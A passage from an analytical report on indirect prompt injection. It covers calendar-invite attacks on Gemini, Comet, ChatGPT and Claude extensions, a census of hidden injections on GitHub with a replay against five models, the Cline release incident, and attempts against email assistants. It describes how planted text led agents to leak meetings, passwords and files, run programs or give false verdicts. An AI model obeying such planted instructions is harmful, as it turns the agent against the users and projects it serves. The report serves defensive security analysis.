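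(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

which counts as "unlikely". Six risks fall to medium, four to low and four to very low.

The result is fragile, because the next band, "moderately likely", starts at 1.2. If preparation took a few weeks instead of several months, the preparation score would rise from 0 to 1 and the average to 1.33. All six medium risks, including video streaming and email theft, would then be high. Two of the proposed safeguards also overlap with rules that Gemini already had when the attacks worked: agents share only their output, and only the orchestrator can start other agents. The researchers would add user confirmation when an agent uses several tools in a row, which is more likely to help.

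### A second leak from Gemini

In January 2026, about seven months after Google's statement, the security company Miggo published another attack on Gemini. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Google had already dealt with the flaw.

Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) describes an attack that planted text in a calendar event's description. When the user asked whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini told them the slot was free. It also created a new event and wrote a summary of the user's private meetings in that event's description. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

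SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* describes the attack as a way around Google Calendar's privacy controls, which limit who can see a meeting. Gemini could read private meetings and write somewhere other people could see. The leak of private repositories through GitHub's connector had the same structure.

This attack is what Nassi and colleagues call tool misuse, and they had rated their only example of it a medium risk. They expected that stealing meeting details would require the phone's browser, but the calendar agent alone was enough. Removing suspicious links would not have stopped the attack, because the data never left Google Calendar. A request for approval might have stopped it, but Gemini apparently created the event without one.

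Calendar data can also leak through other entry points. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (December 2025) lists a zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise, the version of Gemini for companies, that exposed Gmail, Calendar and Docs data. The entry records a fix and no actual harm.

### From an invitation to local files and passwords

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can open pages, click and fill in forms for its user. On 3 March 2026, Zenity Labs (2026) disclosed a group of flaws in Comet and similar browsers. In *PerplexedBrowser*, the user asks Comet to accept a meeting, and instructions in the invitation lead the agent to read files on the user's computer and send their contents to the attacker, all in under a minute.

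Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack, but they did not change the outcome because the agent continued and the data had already left the computer.

A second attack targeted the password manager 1Password. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed the user in to the web version automatically, so the agent could open the user's vault and send out passwords. In a more serious version, the agent changed the account password and collected what the attacker needed to take over the account. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

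Zenity reported the flaws in October and November 2025. Perplexity responded by changing Comet's code to block access to local files, so that the block no longer depends on the model. Zenity praised this approach but then found a way around the block, and Perplexity released a second fix in February 2026. Perplexity's protection is on by default. 1Password added options to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before it fills in a password, but users have to enable these themselves. They also have to choose which sensitive websites Comet may not visit.

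### Who is responsible when users approve everything?

Two other disclosures led to no fix. In September 2025, the security company EdisonWatch demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT shortly after OpenAI let it connect to outside tools through MCP. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* reports that the victim didn't have to accept the calendar invitation. When the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar and help prepare for the day, it searched their inbox for sensitive information and sent it to the attacker.

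The feature was available only in developer mode, and the user had to approve each of ChatGPT's actions. EdisonWatch's founder, Eito Miyamura, expected this to be weak protection because tired users "will just trust the AI" and keep clicking to approve. The demonstration didn't test that prediction on real users. EdisonWatch did not report the attack to OpenAI because it considered this type of weakness well known and not specific to ChatGPT.

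Five months later, the security company LayerX showed that an invitation could let an attacker take over the user's computer. The attack used Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's Claude to programs and files on the user's machine. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* explains that these add-ons run with the user's full permissions and without a sandbox. Claude decides which ones to use and in what order. LayerX asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained instructions to download and run a program, and Claude passed the job to an extension that can execute commands.

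That request gave Claude more room to act than a question about Saturday would. LayerX argues that a human assistant would have understood it as a request to sort out scheduling conflicts, which seems right. But the user had still asked Claude to act on what was in the calendar, so we can't infer much from the test about what Claude would do if asked only to list the week's meetings.

LayerX's own researcher, Roy Paz, gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The figure of 10,000 affected users may be too high. The attack requires a connected calendar, an extension that can run commands, and permission for that extension to run without asking, and LayerX doesn't say how many of the 10,000 had all three.

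Anthropic declined to make a change and said the flaw fell outside its threat model, meaning the set of attacks it designs against. A spokesperson pointed out that the victim must have installed the tools deliberately and allowed them to run without prompts. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* quotes Anthropic's statement to the press that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices". Paz wanted a model of shared responsibility, in which users and AI companies know who must secure each part of the system.

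Anthropic is right that the attack depends on choices the user made. But its advice to be as careful with extensions as with any other third-party software is better suited to malicious extensions. In this attack, the extension worked as intended, and the harmful instruction came from someone who had only sent an invitation.

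## How often do such attacks occur outside research?

Most evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from researchers attacking their own accounts, which shows that an attack can work but not how often anyone else tries it. The best evidence of real attempts comes from GitHub, where issues and pull requests are public, so anyone can count the attempts. Email is private, so outsiders rely mostly on what security companies choose to report.

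### The GitHub census

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), of the security company Radware, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't show to human readers but that an agent receives. These included every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest came from an incomplete archive of GitHub activity that includes comments and goes back to August 2025. They also searched the README files, which introduce a project to visitors, of the two million repositories with the most stars.

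Hidden text is common on GitHub and usually innocent. About 4.9 million of the items searched (3.4 percent) contained some, and much of it was notes to human editors. Two language models narrowed these down to 13,141 items that seemed to address an AI. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own templates, so the person posting hadn't written it. GitHub copies these templates into new issues and pull requests as forms to fill in. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched.

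Only 43 of the 2,281 were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items. Among the README files, 107 contained hidden text aimed at AI, and four of those were attacks.

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to turn someone else's agent against the people it works for, no matter who wrote it. A project can tell its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. Owners who plant instructions to test their own agents aren't attackers, but those who target their visitors' agents are. The README attacks were of this second kind and used two texts, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One was meant to make visitors' assistants buy a digital token, and the other contained instructions for coding agents to carry out a long download and training job without asking the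 user.

| Use of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A project tells contributors' agents not to fill in the section meant for a person |
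| Attacks | 43 | 2% | An outsider tries to get an agent to reveal credentials |

The coordination notes grew fastest, from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September. They could become a target, because anyone who can comment can post a note that looks the same. In ten projects, 47 notes recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the software reading these notes verifies who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real notes.

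### Why the researchers checked by hand

Before the hand review, the stronger of the two language models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks. The researchers confirmed 32 of them, or 3 percent. They rejected 830 outright, and another 101 were projects' notes to their own agents, which are often phrased as orders. The model had labelled the other 11 real attacks as attempts to steer what an AI writes. It therefore reported about 24 times as many attacks as there were and missed a quarter of the real ones.

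The models received only an item's title, its hidden text and a few details such as the repository's name. The human reviewers could also read the visible text, the project's code and the author's history. This supports Chang and colleagues' argument that nobody can identify an injection from its wording alone. Searching a month of GitHub activity for typical attack phrases did little better. Of the 123 candidates it produced, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

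These errors are a good reason to distrust any count of "detected" injections that relies on an automatic classifier. Hand review also has limits, because it can't recover attacks that the models discarded earlier and some decisions were matters of judgement. A second reviewer independently labelled a sample of 243 items, but the paper doesn't report how often the two sets of labels agreed.

One such decision was how to treat security researchers. Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 openly declared tests that could do no harm. They included six attacks that would have sent data to services researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, because those services can also receive real secrets. Most attackers also had well-established accounts, with a median age of 2.8 years. Some may have been looking for a bug bounty, so not all 43 attacks were necessarily criminal.

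### Whose agents the attackers chose

Twenty-four of the 43 attacks (56 percent) targeted a particular agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these agents sorted new issues, five ran commands in automated workflows and two reviewed code. The other 19 targeted any agent that read the item.

Nineteen attacks tried to steal credentials or other secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for a side job, and eight tried to make it give a false verdict, such as approving an issue it should have held back. One account made 11 of the side-job attacks by posting the same issue in 11 of its own repositories on a single day, asking any agent that worked on it to promote the account's projects. Excluding those 11, three quarters of the attacks addressed a particular agent.

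The attackers also favoured prominent projects. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project's workflow.

This makes the average rate misleading for any one project. At one attack per 3.3 million items, a project that received 1,000 items a year would receive an attack about once every 3,300 years. Google's repository for Gemini CLI received four attacks between March and August 2026. A well-known project with a public triage agent faces far more risk than the average suggests, and a small project that no attacker has noticed may face less.

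When the researchers checked again on 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. The account that posted the 11 identical issues had removed seven of them, and only one of the attacked projects had deleted an attack. Closing an issue leaves its text in place, so an agent can still read it months later.

### Would these attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 attacks to five models to test how agents might respond, which a count of planted text can't show. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The researchers recorded the tool calls the models requested but didn't carry them out. They also ran every case without the hidden text to check that it had caused any harmful requests.

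| Model | Followed the attack | Pointed out the attack | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 24 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 0 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, followed eight attacks (19 percent), seven fully and one partly. It followed half of the attacks meant to get a false verdict but only four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. Seven of its eight failures occurred when it acted as an issue-sorting agent. Nakibly and Babo point out that a small, fast model is the natural choice for that job because the agent runs on every new issue.

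The other four models followed none, although Opus's record looks less impressive because it returned no answer in about half the cases. This stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. Opus gave no answer in six cases even without the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible text.

Each model gave one response per case, so the researchers could judge only the first step of multi-step attacks. Even if the models behaved consistently, 0 of 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 percent for attacks like these. The models' instructions only approximated those of the real projects, and GitInject's live tests on GitHub showed that simulated tools can miss attacks that work on a real machine. The replay also used recent models, while the attacked projects may have been running older ones. It therefore doesn't show whether any of the 43 attacks succeeded against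 its actual target.

The count is a minimum. It leaves out visible injections, including those in titles, and all injections in commit messages, source code and instruction files. Instruction files were the most effective route in GitInject's tests. Coverage of comments was also limited, because by August 2026 the archive held only about 2 percent of GitHub's issue volume.

### The Cline incident

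Leaving out visible titles matters because one such title may have led to the unauthorised release of Cline in February 2026, the best-documented case with real consequences.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could trigger Claude by opening an issue, and Claude could run commands. The workflow had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared stored files with another workflow, which published nightly versions of Cline and held the credentials to do so. Someone who gained control of the first workflow could therefore reach the second.

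The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this flaw on 1 January 2026. According to *Clinejection* (2026), Khan sent several more messages but got no useful reply, and so published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials.

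On 17 February, an unknown person used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that installed OpenClaw, the open-source AI assistant, on users' machines without asking. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

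Cline found no other changes to the program and no theft of user data. Its editor extensions, which have many more users, were unaffected. The company describes the impact on users as low, which seems fair compared with what the attacker could have published using the same token.

The attacker probably first got in through a prompt injected into a GitHub issue, but the public evidence is circumstantial. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* presents this as fact. Cline's post-mortem says only that an attacker "could" have used an issue title this way, though it also says that someone later used the exposed token. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says the starting point is unclear. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction that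 draws on public GitHub records, lists several test issues opened and closed on Cline's repository in late January by an account it identifies as the attacker's.

Khan apparently did not create those test issues. In a statement quoted in the AI Incident Database, Khan denies overt testing on Cline's repository and describes working on a copy. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every attempt on that copy, so the route was usable. The dates are also consistent with an attacker having used it.

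Besides the injection, the attacker needed the link between the two workflows, and the release on 17 February was possible only because Cline had deleted the wrong token eight days earlier. Cline has since stopped using AI to sort issues. It says that giving a model command access while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Criminal attempts against email assistants

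There is good evidence that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection on email assistants, but much less evidence that it has worked. According to Mascellino's account of the October 2026 Barracuda report, one email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader, along with instructions that could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent. Another email, an invoice, was designed to add a false task to the assistant's summary, telling an employee to change a supplier's payment details.

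Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the article reports no confirmed victim. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, covers the same research for the security company Malwarebytes, so it doesn't count as a second sighting. Arntz cautions that the planted text reaches the model only if the assistant's software passes it on when preparing the email.

Two weeks later, on 22 October, Sublime Security observed a separate invoice fraud attempt, which Trent (2026) describes in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, asked for about $88,000 and included invented earlier replies to make the request look like part of an existing conversation. They also contained hidden instructions for any AI agent that read them. Most of the deception was aimed at the person, so even a payment wouldn't have shown that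 the injection worked.

Criminals can also buy tools for these attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, reports advertisements on criminal forums for programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Prices start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDFs as the seller intended. It had not yet seen criminals use such emails regularly or on a large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) relays these findings.

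| Evidence | What someone observed | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub census | 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, four in README files | None established |
| Cline | An unauthorised release, probably made possible by an injected issue | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads |
| Barracuda | Phishing emails with instructions for assistants | None reported |
| Sublime Security | Invoice fraud with instructions for agents | None established |
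| Proofpoint | Tools for sale on criminal forums | None reported |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Proofpoint sells email security, and KnowBe4's *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* appears on a site that also advertises the company's email security products and a tool called Agent Risk Manager. Such companies have a reason to publicise a striking example without saying how rare it is, though this doesn't make the reported emails any less real. Proofpoint's statement that these attacks aren't yet used at large scale is more persuasive because a more alarming answer would have suited its business better.

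Laboratory results can also be mistaken for field evidence. ReversingLabs, another security company, describes a Forcepoint test in which planted text replaced an email's real contents in an AI summary. A Forcepoint researcher said the attack works reliably "in production conditions", but the test used a single summariser with no safeguards. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs a project on AI security at the non-profit OWASP, told ReversingLabs that evidence of broad exploitation was still limited, and reported seeing no sign of a routine, large-scale email technique.

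### What does the rarity show?

One reading is that the risk is modest. Attackers have had more than three years since Greshake and colleagues described the technique, yet the census found few attacks, and four of five current models followed none of the instructions in them. Proofpoint suggests that there are few attacks because criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. The number of attacks on GitHub also showed no clear trend from June to September 2026, although the number of new issues and pull requests grew by 55 percent.

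The other interpretation is that attacks are rare because agents with useful permissions are still new, and that many attacks go unnoticed. Proofpoint expects more criminals to target AI systems as the number of systems worth attacking grows. People do use the technique where the benefit is obvious. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1 percent of résumés, tens of thousands of times the rate of attacks in the GitHub census. Job applicants may face no consequences if the attempt fails.

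Poor detection is a better explanation for the small number of known attacks in email than on GitHub. Planted text on GitHub usually stays public, and the researchers searched every new issue and pull request for four months, so they are unlikely to have missed many hidden attacks there. No one has searched private mailboxes in a similar way. A successful attack on an email assistant, such as EchoLeak, can also leave the victim with nothing to report.

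Nakibly and Babo conclude that prompt injection does occur on GitHub but is not yet widespread. That seems right, but the risk depends on the potential damage as well as the number of attempts. In Cline's case, one exposed token was enough to put unwanted software on developers' machines. Repeating the census in a year would show whether attacks on GitHub are growing along with the number of agents. For email, the most useful figure would be how often assistants act on planted instructions in real mailboxes, and the companies that run those assistants are best placed to measure it.

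## Which design weaknesses do the studies have in common?

The demonstrations against coding, email and calendar assistants keep exploiting the same few weaknesses, though attackers rarely seem to use these techniques so far. Most of the attacks need more than one weakness. EchoLeak worked because the model followed instructions in a stranger's email, Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, and its answer could send data outside the company.

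| Weakness | Coding | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and data share one stream | A public issue led Claude to reveal private repositories | EchoLeak | Event titles redirected Gemini |
| The harness treats an outsider's file as trusted instructions | Instruction files added by pull requests | No case | No case |
| The assistant uses its user's permissions on a stranger's word | Cursor ran planted commands | All 63 applications gave up private data | Claude downloaded and ran a program |
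| Private data, untrusted content and a way out meet in one session | GitHub's connector | EchoLeak, ReLeak and ShadowLeak | Gemini copied private meetings into an event others could see |
| Text loses its origin on the way | Outside content became a rule in an instruction file | One agent passed a planted request to another | Gemini's calendar agent passed event titles to the orchestrator |
| The person and the assistant see different text | Hidden text in GitHub issues | Invoice fraud with hidden instructions | No clear case |

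"No case" means only that the studies covered here report none. The email and calendar assistants they tested don't load instruction files from strangers, so there was little to find in that row.

### Instructions and data share one stream

A model receives its whole context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The harness inserts role tags to mark where the developer's instructions, the user's message and tool output begin and end. An attacker normally can't insert real tags, but the model uses them as only one of several clues to who wrote a piece of text.

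*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the tags affect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate this role from the model's internal state. The training texts were identical web passages wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then wrapped user messages from 200 real conversations in the tags for tool output. Despite these tags, the probes gave the "user" role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, while the "tool" role stayed below 20 percent.

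This confusion predicts whether an attack works. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the planted request stayed the same and only the text around it changed. The attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probe scored the request as least like the user's words, and 70 percent of the time when it scored the request as most like them.

This correlation could have another cause, but a separate test with harmful requests gives stronger evidence. In that test, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning. When the researchers rewrote the text to remove that style but keep the argument, its success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The probe results come from four open models of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may distinguish roles better.

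Models' internal states can carry some information about where text comes from. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same command, either as a user's request or as part of a note to summarise. Some versions had quotation marks and some didn't. A probe told the two roles apart with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training it. A classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.51.

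Attacks can still hijack such models, because a signal that a probe can read may have little influence on what the model does. Yu and colleagues tested this in one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B. They replaced the part of its internal state that tracks role at different layers, the successive steps in which the model processes text. Replacing it in layers 8 to 16 never changed which tool the model chose, even though a probe could already read the role there. Replacing it in layers 18 to 22 changed the choice 82 to 98 percent of the time.

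The two papers can be reconciled because they tested different kinds of prompts. In the controlled prompts of Yu and colleagues, the user's wording made clear what the command was for, and the data was not disguised as anything else. Ye and colleagues studied text that sounds as if it comes from a different role than the one in its tag. A model may well register the source of text in the easy cases but lose track of it when it matters, which is when an attacker imitates the user.

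### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Willison makes the same comparison in the post on EchoLeak, writing that a model receives everything joined together, as in a classic SQL injection.

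Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database treats that text only as a value, so it can't become a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that comparing the two could mislead developers into expecting a similar fix. He explains that a database treats commands and values differently, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to give instructions priority, marking the data and scanning for attacks all try to add the distinction to a system that lacks it.

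David C lists marking among the techniques that make attacks harder, but the benefit probably depends on the attack. Markers made no measurable difference against the false claims about mailboxes that Wu and colleagues tested.

Willison and David C agree about the cause but disagree, mostly, about what a developer will do after hearing the comparison with SQL injection. Someone who thinks of SQL may look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, install a product advertised as one and stop worrying. David C says there is "a good chance" that no complete fix will ever appear. That is an expert's judgement about current models and doesn't rule out a future design that keeps the two kinds of text apart. In the meantime, the history of SQL injection offers little reassurance. Attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and before most had protected themselves,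 and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

### The harness gives a stranger's file the owner's authority

Even a model that followed every tag would fail if the harness applied the wrong tag. In GitInject, for example, the harness presented instruction files from strangers' pull requests as the owner's guidance.

Developers want to keep instructions with the project, so harnesses recognise an instruction file by its name and location. Neither shows who wrote the file, but GitHub records which files a pull request adds, so in this case the harness could find out that the file came from an outsider.

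Harnesses can misattribute requests as well as files. In the SearchLeak attack, Copilot received text from a link as the user's own question. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a related flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), a click could start any of nine built-in tasks, but the extension didn't check that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, and as critical for users who had let Claude act without asking.

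That case involved no planted text, so it isn't indirect prompt injection, but it shows that an attacker can sometimes get a user's authority from the harness without manipulating the model.

### The assistant acts as a confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a company that rented out computer time.

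The compiler collected usage statistics, so the company let it write files in the compiler's directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one gave it the name of the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there. It was, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

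Each part did what its designers intended, and nobody had broken into anything. Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. An assistant has a similar problem when it reads a stranger's email with its user's permissions. The harness checks that the user may open a document or run a command, but it usually doesn't check whether the user or the email prompted the request.

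The cases range from Cursor running planted commands on a developer's machine to Gemini opening a researcher's windows. David C suggests estimating the worst case by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools.

Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since the user had none for the billing records, a request to write to them would fail. This works because ordinary code can be written to use a particular capability for a particular job. A language model, however, chooses its next action from everything it has read, so a stranger's text can influence which permission it uses and for what. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what they can do when confused. Later designs adapt Hardy's idea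 by putting the check outside the model.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Most of the data thefts relied on a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send that data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, whatever the model does.

Each ability is ordinary by itself, and an inbox supplies the first two. GitHub's connector supplied all three because it could read strangers' issues, open private repositories and publish pull requests. The combination can also arise from tools that are each safe alone, since MCP makes it easy for users to connect tools from several suppliers. Willison points out that no supplier can then protect the user from the combination.

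Vendors usually respond by blocking the particular channel the attack used to send data out. Willison counts 17 cases in products from April 2023 to June 2025 and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly in this way. Other channels usually remain, because an assistant can send a few words to someone else's server by loading an image, following a link or searching the web.

A common safeguard is a list of approved sites that the assistant may contact. Several later cases, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes, turned on who could use the approved sites:

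- Salesforce's AgentForce, an assistant for sales teams, trusted a web domain that Salesforce had let lapse. Researchers registered it and received customer data there (September 2025).
- Google's coding assistant Antigravity trusted by default a public site where anyone can collect incoming data (November 2025).
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, trusted Anthropic's own servers. An attacker with an account there could receive the victim's files (January 2026).

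In all three cases, the assistant contacted only approved addresses, but the lists of approved addresses restricted where data could go, not who could read it there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a subtler version of this problem in May 2026. The agent could email its own user without approval, and opening such an email could load an image from an outside server and leak links to the user's files.

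The trifecta explains data theft but not other harms. Gemini deleted a calendar event without sending any data out, and an AI code reviewer can overlook a security flaw without having access to private data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting introduced in June 2026 that limits outgoing requests, has the same limitation. Willison quotes OpenAI's warning that planted text could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response" when the setting is on.

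### Text loses its origin on the way

Assistants often consist of several components that pass text to each other without a reliable record of who wrote it. The receiving component tends to give the text the same level of trust as the component that delivered it. This happened when Gemini's calendar agent passed text to the orchestrator, and probably also among the cooperating agents that Chang, Bao and colleagues tested.

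Stored text has the same problem, whether it is in Gemini's notes about a user or in a coding assistant's own instruction file. The original email or web page may be gone by the time the assistant reads the stored version. The stored text looks like the user's preference or the project's policy, so saving an instruction from untrusted content gives it more authority.

If the origin of text is lost, repairs inside the model may also be harder. Yu and colleagues found internal adjustments that reduced attacks through a given channel, such as tool output or stored memory, but they mostly worked poorly on other channels, even though the probe could still read the role of the text. A model adjusted to resist instructions injected into web pages might still follow those injected into its own notes.

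### The person and the assistant see different text

An assistant often receives a document's underlying text, including parts that the program doesn't display to people. The hidden text that Nakibly and Babo counted on GitHub is one example.

An attacker can also control which version of a page each reader gets. In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul showed that a website could make Claude reveal a user's name, city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier conversations. The site served the harmful page only to Claude. According to Willison's account, a suspicious user who visited the same address would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability by restricting which links Claude can follow.

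This weakness mainly undermines human review. A user can't object to an instruction they never saw, and someone asked to approve an action may not know what prompted it. Showing people the full text would help only partly, because visible instructions can also work if the agent reads them before any person does. GitInject's instruction files were in plain view in the pull requests, and the issue title that probably let an attacker into Cline's systems was visible to everyone.

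### What belongs to the model and what belongs to the harness

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a January 2026 survey by Maloyan and Namiot, draws on 78 studies and catalogues 42 attack techniques and 18 defences. They trace the problem to the model's inability to separate instructions from data reliably, and recommend architectural changes to assistants over filters.

The survey rates the vulnerability of Claude Code as low, GitHub Copilot as high and Cursor as critical. These differences come almost entirely from the harness rather than the model. Claude Code asked for confirmation before using tools and isolated its MCP servers, while Cursor allowed automatic approval and didn't restrict outgoing connections. The survey also criticises the permissions for Claude Code's skills, which name a type of tool without limiting what it can access. A skill with permission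 to read files can read any file, including ones outside the project.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and a single release can make them outdated. Willison reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most Claude Code plans. In this mode, software allows or blocks actions, and the developer approves far fewer of them. Users could already turn confirmation off before that change, and in the package study Claude Code often imported the attacker's package when it ran without confirmation.

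False labels would still be a problem even if a model always obeyed the labels on its text and never took orders from anything marked as outside content. Such a model would still obey a pull request's instruction file that the harness had wrongly labelled as the owner's, or a planted rule that it found among the user's saved preferences. The shared stream would no longer be a problem for this model. Broad permissions, the trifecta and hidden text would matter much less, because they do harm mainly after the model has followed an outsider's instructions.

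An unreliable model in a carefully designed harness would still be fooled, but it would have fewer permissions to misuse and fewer ways to send data out. Vendors who can't fix the model can still improve the harness, which is the only place where false labels can be fixed.

### What the survey's "over 85 percent" rests on

Maloyan and Namiot report in their abstract that attack success rates against state-of-the-art defences exceed 85 percent when attackers adapt to the defence. The evidence for this figure is narrower than the abstract's wording, which suggests a combined result from 78 studies of coding assistants.

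Its main support appears to be *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on 12 published defences and exceeded 90 percent success against most of them. None of the 12 tests used a coding assistant. Two of the defences deal with jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves, and most of the others were tested on simulated office, travel and chat tasks. Some results also fall short of 85 percent. Attacks on a detector called PIGuard succeeded 71 percent of the time. Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time, rising to 95 percent once the attackers knew how it worked.

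These percentages are success rates for persistent attackers. An automated search tried many versions of each attack, using the failures to improve later versions, and the attack counted as a success if any version worked. A single planted email would succeed much less often. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the figures aren't necessarily comparable between defences because the tests differed, so there is no meaningful average.

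The survey's conclusion reuses "85%+" for a different quantity, the share of attack types that compromised at least one major platform. This figure comes from *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor. An attack type that worked only on Cursor would still count toward it. For prompt injection itself, *MCPSecBench* reports a success rate of 0 percent on Claude Desktop and 100 percent on Cursor. The 17 types also include intercepting network traffic and exploiting an ordinary software flaw, neither of which requires a model to follow planted text.

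The evidence supports the survey's broader point that a determined attacker can defeat most published defences. But neither version of the 85 percent figure estimates how often attacks on coding assistants succeed.

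## How much do better models and filters help?

Developers can make an assistant harder to fool without reducing its permissions. They can choose a model that resists planted text, or add software that marks or screens the text. Both approaches lower the attack success rate, sometimes by a lot, but the benefit depends heavily on who writes the attacks and how many attempts they get.

### How the defences work

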